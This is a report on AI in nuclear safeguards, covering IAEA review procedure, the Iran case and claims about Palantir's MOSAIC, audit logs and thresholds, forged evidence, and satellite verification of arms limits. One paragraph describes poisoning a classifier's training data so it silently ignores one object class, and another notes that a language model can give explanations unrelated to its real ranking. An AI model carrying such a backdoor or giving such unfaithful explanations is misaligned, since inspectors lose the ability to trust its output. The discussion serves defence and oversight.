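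Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most in safeguards. In the 10,000-image example, a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99 percent of the images but miss every relevant one. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures, and that experts often struggle to spot an AI's errors.

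Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research that linked inaccurate AI output to bad decisions by users. The researchers conclude that good AI performance and brief training are not enough to make such a system safe. They want organisations to test people and software together, both when the software performs well and when it performs badly.

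An inspectorate would find it hardest to measure the share of the software's misses that people find. Estimating a share near 50 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 100 missed items. If the software misses 5 percent of relevant images and 1 percent of images are relevant, testers would need around 200,000 images to collect that many. They can collect misses faster by removing correct flags from known relevant images, much as Sandia did with its boxes. Those images should include blurred and partly hidden ones, which real software is most likely to miss.

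## Who may draw a conclusion, and who answers for it

An inspector who accepts a wrong flag from the software has not yet accused a state of anything, because several groups of IAEA staff examine a finding before it reaches the governments on the Board. Each group can correct the one before it, but no group can correct a software error it cannot see, and the staff may not know what the software did with the evidence.

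### From a flag to the Board of Governors

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the agency's internal procedure. The table shows who decides what, ending with the Board's powers.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Analyst or inspector | Whether an item is credible and relevant |
| State evaluation group | Whether all the information about the state is consistent, and what to check next |
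| Division director and departmental committee | Whether the group's report is sound, and what conclusion to recommend |
| Director General | What to report to the Board |
| Board of Governors | Whether the state has broken its agreement, and whether to report it to the UN Security Council |

Suppose software flags a building that appears in a satellite image but not on the site map a state has submitted. An imagery analyst first confirms that the building exists. The agency can then write to the state for an explanation or send inspectors. If the software had flagged a scientific paper instead, an analyst would ask whether the journal is reputable, whether the results make technical sense and whether the work matters for safeguards.

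The state evaluation group considers the building alongside everything else the agency knows about the state. A country officer leads the group, which uses set methods to limit the effect of any one member's bias. The group writes a report, which the division director must approve and the committee reviews. A separate section in the office of the head of safeguards checks the report's quality.

In an ordinary year, the Board takes note of the Director General's report and authorises publication of a summary. If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, the agency's statute requires them to tell the Director General, who must inform the Board.

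A favourable conclusion means that the agency looked and found no sign of a problem. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first do enough verification, evaluate all the relevant information available to it and address any inconsistencies.

This procedure is much better at catching false accusations than omissions. Several groups examine an item that points to a violation, but if an analyst judges an item irrelevant, the agency does not evaluate it further. If software ranks an item so low that no analyst opens it, no person has judged whether it is relevant.

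### What a state can contest

A state can respond long before the Board meets. The IAEA consults the state about problems such as arithmetic errors in its reports, a published paper describing work with nuclear material that its accounts omit, or a measurement or environmental sample that does not match its declarations. The state can correct its records, offer an explanation or give inspectors more access.

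It has much less opportunity to question how the agency weighed the evidence, because the evaluation is internal. *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues from a dialogue between Russian and US experts, points out that the agency's documents do not explain in detail how evaluation groups make their assessments and avoid bias. The paper recommends that the agency publish how it corroborates open-source information and measures its own performance. It argues that the agency could easily do this because these procedures are not particularly sensitive.

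States had similar worries before the agency used much AI. When the agency moved from checking individual facilities to evaluating each state as a whole, some feared the change could lead to biased and politically motivated conclusions. Software that ranks the evidence adds another step that a state can't examine.

Iran's case shows how a finding moves through the procedure. The IAEA had been investigating four Iranian sites since 2019, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). In November 2024, the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment. The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), came out on 31 May 2025. It found that Iran had not credibly explained, in technical terms, undeclared nuclear material and activities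 at three of the sites, and that those sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

Iran contested the report in a reply that the IAEA published. Iran said its security authorities had found new clues that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites, and argued that the treaty does not prohibit enriching uranium to 60 percent.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Iran later stopped admitting inspectors to its affected facilities. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. An agency can therefore reach an unfavourable result without finding any diverted material.

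In September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who denied any non-compliance and attributed the dispute to US and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. By then, Iran was disputing both the evidence and the Board's political judgement.

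A state has little recourse after such a vote. If the Board finds that the agency can't verify that there has been no diversion, the standard safeguards agreement requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it before acting. The state can take most disputes under the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding.

Euratom gives the accused party more protection. Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission can penalize companies that operate nuclear facilities, with measures ranging from a warning to the withdrawal of nuclear material. A company can challenge a penalty in the EU courts, where the Commission would have to defend its evidence. If that evidence included a flag from a video classifier, the company's lawyers could ask how often the classifier is wrong.

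### The IAEA's position on AI

The IAEA's clearest statement on the role of AI is in the report of its January 2025 workshop, which says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A disclaimer in the report says the participants are responsible for the views in it. The agency planned to use the workshop's results when writing its internal policies, so the statement is advice, not a binding rule.

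The workshop also recommended audits, documentation, staff training and quality control of AI output throughout a system's life. It did not specify who must approve a new model, how long the agency should keep records or what happens when an analyst disagrees with a model's output. The agency already had guidelines for the use of generative AI, which it lists among its work in 2024 (IAEA, 2025), but it is unclear whether they bind safeguards staff. The agency does not appear to have published a binding rule on AI in safeguards since the workshop.

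The IAEA has so far been cautious in using AI for safeguards. By mid-2025, it had introduced a chatbot for its safeguards department, mainly for administrative support, using a language model that runs offline. Software also collects open-source items automatically, and an analyst validates them. The agency authorises its deep learning models for video review one facility at a time, so somebody has to decide that a model works at a facility before inspectors there rely on it. By mid-2025, it had authorised these models at seven facilities in Canada.

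The ban on recommending conclusions is hard to apply. The agency allows a model to recommend what an analyst should read by ranking documents. But a model that summarises 50 documents as consistent with a state's declaration comes close to recommending a conclusion, even if an analyst then edits the summary. A binding rule would have to define the limit, for example by barring models from drafting the part of an evaluation report that judges whether the evidence is consistent.

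Euratom inspectors also keep full control over the outcome of a video review, according to the Joint Research Centre. The IAEA plans to add the centre's Model Trainer to its own review software to complement its existing detector. This should save effort, but it could also make the two inspectorates less independent of each other. They often inspect the same sites, and if both use the same classifier, neither is likely to notice an event that the classifier misses.

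### National rules and the 2026 treaty conference

Since 2007, US intelligence analysts have had to meet the standards in ICD 203, including those on sources and uncertainty. The standards apply to the finished analysis, so an analyst who uses a language model remains responsible for meeting them. But they do not specify how an agency should test the model.

The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security required agencies to test high-impact AI systems and have people oversee them. It also barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label, which marks images that no analyst has interpreted, provides this kind of warning. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the framework and directed a review of policies made under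 that order, which put the framework's future in doubt.

*Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) recounts that presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, in May 2025, at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China opposed the common phrase "meaningful human control" because it has no internationally agreed definition. Both cases concern the use of weapons, not monitoring, but the objection has some merit, since states could agree to such a phrase and then interpret it very differently.

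Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at all.

Alvira proposed that treaty members begin with a less divisive subject, the use of AI in safeguards. Nuclear-weapon states are reluctant to discuss their command systems, but all members should benefit from more efficient inspections. Alvira also suggested that an independent group of experts study the risks and benefits and share its findings with every state.

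This would probably not be easy. Alvira acknowledges that many states without nuclear weapons are wary of strengthening inspections while the nuclear powers make little progress on disarmament. A detailed discussion could also cast doubt on methods that the IAEA is still exploring. It would also raise difficult legal questions, such as who is accountable when AI contributes to an error and how the agency can show that its algorithms treat states equally. The dispute over the IAEA's work in Iran shows how political these questions can become.

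### What MOSAIC was, and what Palantir supplied

Critics have accused the IAEA of letting an algorithm decide that Iran broke its obligations. The accusation centres on MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology). According to the IAEA (2018), the €41 million project ran from 2015 to 2018, and 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 applications. The applications process states' declarations, help staff plan inspections and give them access to hundreds of thousands of digitised documents.

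Abazi and Coyne (2018), who both worked at the IAEA, add in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that the project replaced 20-year-old mainframe technology. They describe custom-built applications for tasks such as nuclear material accounting and managing cameras and seals. Neither their summary nor the agency's announcement mentions Palantir, a US data analysis company that began with funding from the CIA.

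Palantir's role became widely known in May 2018 through Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump*. Citing officials and IAEA documents, Bloomberg reported that the company had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for inspectors. The software was at MOSAIC's "analytical core" and mapped the links between people, places and nuclear material. It also helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, of which there had been 60 in Iran since 2016. An IAEA spokesman replied, without denying Palantir's involvement, that the data-mining programme ran in a secure environment and within the existing legal framework.

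The two accounts are compatible, because a project the agency ran itself could include software from an outside company. Bloomberg put the cost of MOSAIC at $50 million, roughly €41 million at the time, so both figures seem to refer to the whole project. They do not show how much the agency paid Palantir.

Two later critiques blur this distinction, giving the impression that one company's analysis tool was the agency's entire safeguards computer system. In October 2025, PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once*, by Mona Ali Khalil, a former UN and IAEA legal officer, said the agency hired Palantir to modernise its systems in the $50 million project. In March 2026, Byline Times' *Palantir’s Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* called MOSAIC "Palantir's" platform and a $50 million AI system.

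### Did an algorithm produce the findings on Iran?

The PassBlue essay says only that Palantir "apparently" played a role in the IAEA report that Israel and the United States cited to justify their attacks. Byline Times says MOSAIC flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium in Iran between 6 and 12 June 2025, but names no document or witness for this. It also says the flag "reportedly" formed the basis of Israel's intelligence.

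The IAEA issued its main report on 31 May, six days before the earliest date given for this flag, so the flag does not appear to have produced the agency's findings. The investigation behind the report had been running for years. Inspectors had found uranium particles in samples from places that Iran had not declared, and the central question was how the uranium got there.

The agency could also tell without an algorithm that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was growing. Iran itself said, in its reply to the May report, that its stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium was fully under the agency's monitoring and verification, so inspectors could measure it. Software may have helped process their figures, but the evidence was uranium that both sides agreed existed.

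The alleged finding also differs from what the agency told the public. According to Byline Times, MOSAIC's assessment was that Iran might be weeks away from producing several nuclear weapons, but the same article quotes Grossi as saying that the IAEA saw no structured programme to make them. The agency distinguished between having enough enriched uranium for a weapon and building one.

Grossi rejected the accusation in October 2025, in reply to a question at the United Nations. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting, he dismissed the idea that the agency "blindly" follows the conclusions of a mysterious AI platform. He said the agency's people inspect and draw the conclusions, while AI helps to filter and order scientific publications and other open sources.

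Grossi denies here that software draws conclusions or replaces inspections. He does not say whether the agency still uses Palantir's software, and he does not contradict Bloomberg's report that the software helped plan visits. The available records support him on the main point, because the published findings on Iran rest on samples, inspections and Iran's own explanations. There is no public evidence that an algorithm produced them.

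But software can influence an investigation without drawing its conclusion. If it ranks one site above another, inspectors may visit the first and never find out what was at the second. In Bloomberg, Andreas Persbo, then head of the verification group Vertic, warned that a false assumption fed into such a system produces false results: "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real." Inspectors can correct that mistake by visiting the site and finding nothing, but they can't do the same when a low ranking keeps them from visiting.

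To determine how much the software influenced the agency's requests for visits, an investigator would need to know what it showed staff before each request and what other reasons they had for making the request. The records that would show this are not public.

### What would make human control checkable

Grossi's statement that people draw the conclusions may be true, but outsiders currently have to take it on trust. The agency could let them check it while keeping most of the details confidential.

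An auditor reconstructing a decision at the IAEA would have to start with the agency's logs. The IAEA said in 2014 that it logs all activity on its safeguards systems for auditing, as part of its protection against cyberattacks. A security log can show who opened a file, but the auditor also needs to know which version of a model ranked the file, what score it gave, what the analyst saw and what the analyst decided.

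The log should cover low-ranked items too. Suppose inspectors discover a hidden plant and the agency finds that it had collected a relevant paper three years earlier. Without a record of how the paper was handled, the agency could easily fix the wrong thing, because it couldn't tell whether the software ranked the paper too low or an analyst read it and dismissed it. In the first case, it would change the model or its threshold, and in the second, it would change analyst training or review.

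People also need to be able to give reasons for a decision. How much they need to explain the model depends on what it did. If software finds an undeclared building in an image, the analyst can point to the building and the state can look at the same image. Neither side needs to know how the neural network found it. The workshop experts similarly accepted that AI can't always be explained but insisted that people validate its output.

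When a model's anomaly score ranks a company among the most suspicious of several thousand, there may be no single fact to point to. The analyst has to know which features raised the score, such as an unusual supplier or combination of goods, and then look for evidence that supports the suspicion without relying on the score. An agency that can't find any should treat the score as a reason to keep looking and not raise it with a state. It also can't rely on a language model to justify the model's own ranking, because the model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the ranking.

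It is hardest to explain why a document was dismissed when no analyst saw it because it fell below the system's threshold for review. The best substitute for an analyst's reason is a written justification for the threshold, together with regular checks of a random sample of the documents below it.

An auditor should check how often analysts overrule the software, since authority granted on paper may go unused. If tests show that 100 of every 1,000 flags are false, but analysts reject only ten, they are catching at most a tenth of the false alarms. A high rejection rate does not prove good judgement, because analysts may be dismissing correct flags. To find out, the agency would have to include some items with known answers. If analysts have to write a justification only when they disagree with the software, they have an incentive to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove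 it.

None of this helps if analysts have no time. In 2018, the IAEA said that its software had increased the amount of open-source information it collected from tens of thousands of items a year to 140 million. If 100 analysts each spent 1,700 hours a year only reading these items, they would have 4.4 seconds per item. At a more realistic five minutes per item, they could read about two million, or 1.5 percent. Software would have to choose which ones. People could still draw every conclusion, but from a selection they mostly did not make.

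The IAEA already has a way to set standards for this selection. For inspections at declared facilities, it specifies a high, medium or low probability that its checks would detect a diversion, defined as 90, 50 and 20 percent. It could include software and its reviewers in the same calculation. Suppose a set of checks would detect a diversion 90 percent of the time with perfect video review. If the software and inspector together recognise only 95 percent of the relevant events, the probability falls to about 86 percent (0.90 × 0.95). This assumes that detection depends on the video and that no other measure would catch what the review missed. The agency would then have to improve the review or add another check to get back to 90 percent.

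The IAEA describes the effort required to find undeclared activities only in general terms, because nobody knows how many exist. It could still report how many known examples its search software finds in tests. A few such totals would reveal nothing about any particular state, and Hibbs and colleagues have already asked for more information on how the agency measures its performance.

Confidential logs would need a reader independent of the people who built or use the software. The agency has internal and outside auditors who examine its safeguards procedures and information security. They could check a sample of decisions each year and report the results to the Board without identifying the states involved.

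Someone also has to answer for errors. Responsibility for a false accusation is fairly clear, because a division director approves the evaluation report and the Director General presents the findings to the Board. Responsibility for a miss is harder to assign. The analyst did not see the item, the developer did not choose where to use the model, and the director approved a report that did not mention it. Whoever set the threshold may have had the most influence, since the threshold determined how much evidence people would never see. The agency could require a named official to approve each threshold, record the expected miss rate and review the decision when new test results arrive.

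## Forged data, concealment and lost access

An official who approves a threshold relies on tests that used genuine data, but a state with something to hide may supply false documents or images, or keep inspectors out altogether. Software and people can catch some falsified data if they have something genuine to compare it with, but they cannot review data that nobody collected.

### How false data mislead software and people

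In early 2003, the IAEA examined documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. Its staff compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, and in March the agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

A language model that answers from retrieved documents could easily have summarised the same letters as fact. Its search would find a forged letter about a uranium sale because the text closely matches a question about uranium sales. Checking the citation would not expose the forgery, because the letter exists and contains the claims in the summary. A model can compare a letter with genuine ones if asked, but an analyst who knows the country is more likely to think of asking.

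Analysts may be worse than software at detecting forged satellite images. A computer-generated image can look convincing to an analyst, while software can check its shadows and the position of every building against earlier images of the same place. Neither is reliable alone, since a program trained to recognise one kind of forgery may miss a newer kind.

Corrupted training data are harder for a reviewer to notice. If someone adds wrongly labelled examples, a classifier may learn to ignore one kind of object and still work normally on everything else. Ordinary tests would give good results, and the inspector would see no flag when that object appeared. An inspectorate that trains models on its own footage, with its own labels, is less exposed to this than one that downloads a finished model. It can also test each model on examples that no outsider has seen.

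A state can also hide the activity itself. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that software still has difficulty finding nuclear sites in heat-sensing satellite images, partly because states deliberately obscure the signs. Software designed to detect certain equipment will miss it under a roof, though an analyst may question why the roof was built.

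Deliberate deception can also make an average miss rate misleading. Suppose a cask can leave a building by three routes, and video review detects it 95 percent of the time on two of them and 50 percent of the time on the third. The average detection rate is 80 percent, but an operator who knows the weak route faces only a 50 percent chance of detection. An agency therefore has to test the weakest case separately. It also has good reason to keep the result confidential, which limits what it can publish about its own performance.

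### Authentic cameras, seals and samples

When an authenticated camera records an image, it calculates a short code from the image and a secret key. Software at headquarters checks the code, which no longer matches if anyone has changed even one pixel. Times and serial numbers on the images show whether any are missing or repeated. The camera's housing protects the key and is designed to show signs of tampering.

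The code proves that a particular camera recorded a particular image, but not that the object in front of the lens was real. Seals have a similar limit. Before inspectors attach a seal, they record a feature that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern of scratches, and compare it later. A match shows that nobody replaced the seal. If the seal is also undamaged, probably nobody opened the container. But the seal can't show what was inside at the start, so inspectors have to measure the contents before they seal the container.

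A second source helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If 20 news reports rely on the same forged document, software that counts them as 20 separate sources can make the forged claim look proven.

Secret intelligence can supply an independent source of information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how international inspectors receive voluntary tips from national agencies, which have spies and satellites. The inspectors add their own more limited information and then investigate the suspect site. The visit matters because the country that supplies a tip may have its own motives, and the inspectors may never see the original evidence.

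Physical samples are harder to fake from a distance. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle, for example, shows how far someone has enriched the uranium. An agency can send coded parts of a sample to several laboratories, so that none of them knows which state the sample came from. A state can still dispute the explanation for a result, as Iran did when it claimed sabotage.

### An index of hiding and finding

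Methods of hiding a weapons programme and methods of finding one both improve over time. Allison and Herzog's paper, published in December 2025, models this as a race. On one side are technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as AI and 3D printing. On the other are technologies that help to detect it, such as better satellites and sensors. The paper gives each side a score at time t and subtracts one from the other to get a "Relative Advantage Index":

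RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t).

P is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection, and D is the world's ability to detect proliferation. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index (P minus D) starts at −30, meaning detection is well ahead.

P grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. It grows because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons, and it has a ceiling because even a perfect bomb design requires material and equipment. D rises only in steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 after seven. Allison and Herzog chose steps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to the additional protocol.

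The index then determines the chance of detecting a secret programme:

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The chance never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume that states make one secret attempt every 20 years on average. In a second version of their model, attempts become up to four times as frequent once proliferators are far ahead. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments add 32 points to detection within six years and make it more sensitive.

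The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. The doubling times describe the early growth of P.

| P doubles every | Usual detection upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they expect more benefit from controls on AI models and from reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

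The percentages look more precise than they are. Under the detection formula, the chance of detection falls sharply, from 90 percent when detection leads by five points to 21 percent when it trails by five, so nearly all the risk comes after the two curves cross. In the version without extra attempts, each year after the crossing adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 × 0.9). The results therefore depend mostly on when the curves cross, which is determined by the starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose.

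The 0.3 percent in the first row also depends on counting only the first ten years. Under the paper's formulas, the proliferators' curve passes the detection curve about four months later, unless detection improves again. The paper also reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but the formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

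Some of the inputs are based on data. The paper counts two secret programmes that have begun since 1991, in Iran and Syria, which gives about 0.06 attempts a year, close to the 0.05 it uses, but the count leaves out any programme that nobody found. The 25-month doubling time is the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. Nobody has measured whether a more capable model makes it proportionally easier to hide an enrichment plant, so even very fast progress in AI would not establish which row of the table applies.

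The paper therefore rests mainly on judgement. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, meaning an aid to thinking, and acknowledge that they had no precedent for the number of extra attempts and chose figures that seemed plausible. The paper's most useful point is that detection may improve too late if it improves only after a crisis, whatever the exact numbers are.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

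The index assumes that detectors keep their existing tools. In Iran, the IAEA has lost most of them since 13 June 2025, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. The agency stopped its inspections that day and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

The IAEA regained some access for a while. By 27 February 2026, according to the agency, inspectors had made at least one visit to every declared facility undamaged by the attacks, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but had not entered any of the damaged ones. The next day, new US and Israeli strikes halted inspections again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, as of early June, inspectors had since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

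The most worrying gap concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent when the first attacks began. At 60 percent enrichment, that much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of this stock. The agency no longer knows the stock's size, form or location. By mid-November 2026 it had lacked access for 17 months, far longer than its one-month goal for detecting a diversion.

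Analysts in Vienna could still study commercial satellite images. The table shows how much they learned from them.

| Place | What the images showed | What the IAEA still did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium | Regular vehicle traffic near the entrance | Whether the uranium was still there |
| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants | Activity at both sites, and new damage to Natanz's entrance buildings in March 2026 | What the activity was for |
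| Khondab heavy water plant | Severe damage in March 2026 | Whether Iran had stopped all heavy water work |

A newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is an even harder case. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The Institute for Science and International Security judges in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that Iran meant to put the plant inside the tunnel complex. Diplomats have reportedly said the same, but the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

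Diplomacy has not restored access. In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said it required Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

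Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran also told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but that it would resume full safeguards once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The agency maintains that Iran can't make its obligations depend on the removal of threats.

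### Why analysis cannot restore continuity of knowledge

A single gap in monitoring can break continuity of knowledge. Suppose inspectors weighed a cylinder of uranium, sealed it and left it under a camera. As long as the seal and the recording are intact, they know what is inside without weighing it again. If one day of the recording is missing and someone could have opened or exchanged the cylinder that day, they have to repeat the measurement.

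Software can search every satellite image since June 2025, but more images do not necessarily help. An analyst can update the odds that Iran has moved the uranium with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(images | moved) / P(images | not moved).

Trucks at a tunnel entrance may be removing uranium or clearing rubble. If satellite images of the trucks are equally likely under both explanations, the odds stay the same, however many such images the software finds. A picture of workers loading uranium cylinders inside the tunnel would be more informative, but a satellite can't take one.

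Some of Iran's uranium may have left its last recorded location before the bombs fell, so the old records are not enough to locate it. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and that it would explain them later (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*).

Other gaps predate the war. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. The International Crisis Group quotes an earlier warning from Grossi that Iran was seriously weakening the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge by refusing access to monitoring equipment.

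A new baseline would require Iran to report what it has and inspectors to find, count and measure it. Even then, if inspectors recovered only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the rest would contain almost 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly one significant quantity. The missing uranium could be under rubble, scattered by an explosion or hidden at another site. Samples and production records could help narrow the explanations, and software could help compare the records, but only after inspectors had returned.

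### Verifying arms limits without inspectors

If inspectors can't enter a site, a state could instead help others observe it by satellite. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes this for limits on US and Russian nuclear weapons. The report, published by the Federation of American Scientists, looks for a replacement for New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and relied partly on visits to bases.

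Both countries have long watched each other with their own satellites and other intelligence. Morić and Korda want them to add "cooperative technical means", steps that make weapons easier to see and count from orbit. The countries would keep the old limits, resume exchanging data and agree not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also have to do the following:

- open selected missile silos and submarine hatches while a satellite passes;
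- paint identifying codes on bombers and mobile launchers;
- uncover the front of a chosen missile so that observers can count its re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads;
- keep undeclared traffic away from warhead stores.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and an AI program would use their images to detect, classify and count bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper camera at the aircraft. Remote inspectors would read the codes and check that each bomber was where its owner had declared it to be.

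Software would compare radar signals from successive passes near warhead stores, which can reveal disturbed ground or vehicle tracks. States could cover access roads with compacted sand to make tracks clearer. The software would alert inspectors to anything unusual.

Some evidence suggests that remote monitoring can detect large violations. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But that judgement could also draw on secret intelligence, so it does not show what satellites and software can do alone. Morić and Korda illustrate automated aircraft counting with radar images of a Russian air base, which shows that the method is feasible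 but not how often it fails.

A state could also hide work by doing it between satellite passes, since orbits are predictable. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia estimate that loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. Satellites that pass at least every 12 hours would see part of the work if conditions were good. Four passes a day would not be enough if all of them came in the morning, because the state could load the missile in the longest gap.

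Decoys are a more basic problem. A satellite can count re-entry vehicles but can't tell whether they contain nuclear material, whereas New START inspectors could use radiation detectors to check an object that the host declared non-nuclear. Morić and Korda reply that the count still sets an upper limit on the number of warheads on that missile, and that a state gains little by presenting a decoy as a warhead. For silos, where a cover or an inflatable object could mislead a satellite, they suggest lighting the inside or painting missiles in distinctive colours. These measures help more with honest mistakes than with a state determined to cheat.

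They accept that a state could hide a few weapons, but argue that a build-up large enough to matter would be visible and increasingly expensive to conceal. This argument is fairly strong for two countries with well over a thousand deployed warheads each, since ten extra warheads would be less than 1 percent of the old limit. It works poorly for non-proliferation, where a state's first weapon matters most.

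States may also fear that better monitoring means better spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that most research on new verification technology considers the gain in transparency but neglects the harm to security. An exposed warhead section is visible to any country with a good satellite overhead. Morić and Korda answer that the parties could keep the viewing window short and its timing secret, and that a sensor hundreds of kilometres away can't reveal how a warhead works.

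The arrangement depends on states continuing to cooperate. Morić and Korda argue that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of a violation than most inspections provide. But Iran's case shows how little a refusal can reveal to the IAEA, since a state might refuse access because it has moved its uranium or because it fears that inspection reports will help someone bomb it again.

Even this plan eventually includes some visits. Inspectors would first visit sites that a state declares free of nuclear weapons to confirm that there were none, and satellites would then watch for new construction or large deliveries. Satellites could do the same kind of follow-up in Iran, but only after inspectors had located and measured the uranium.
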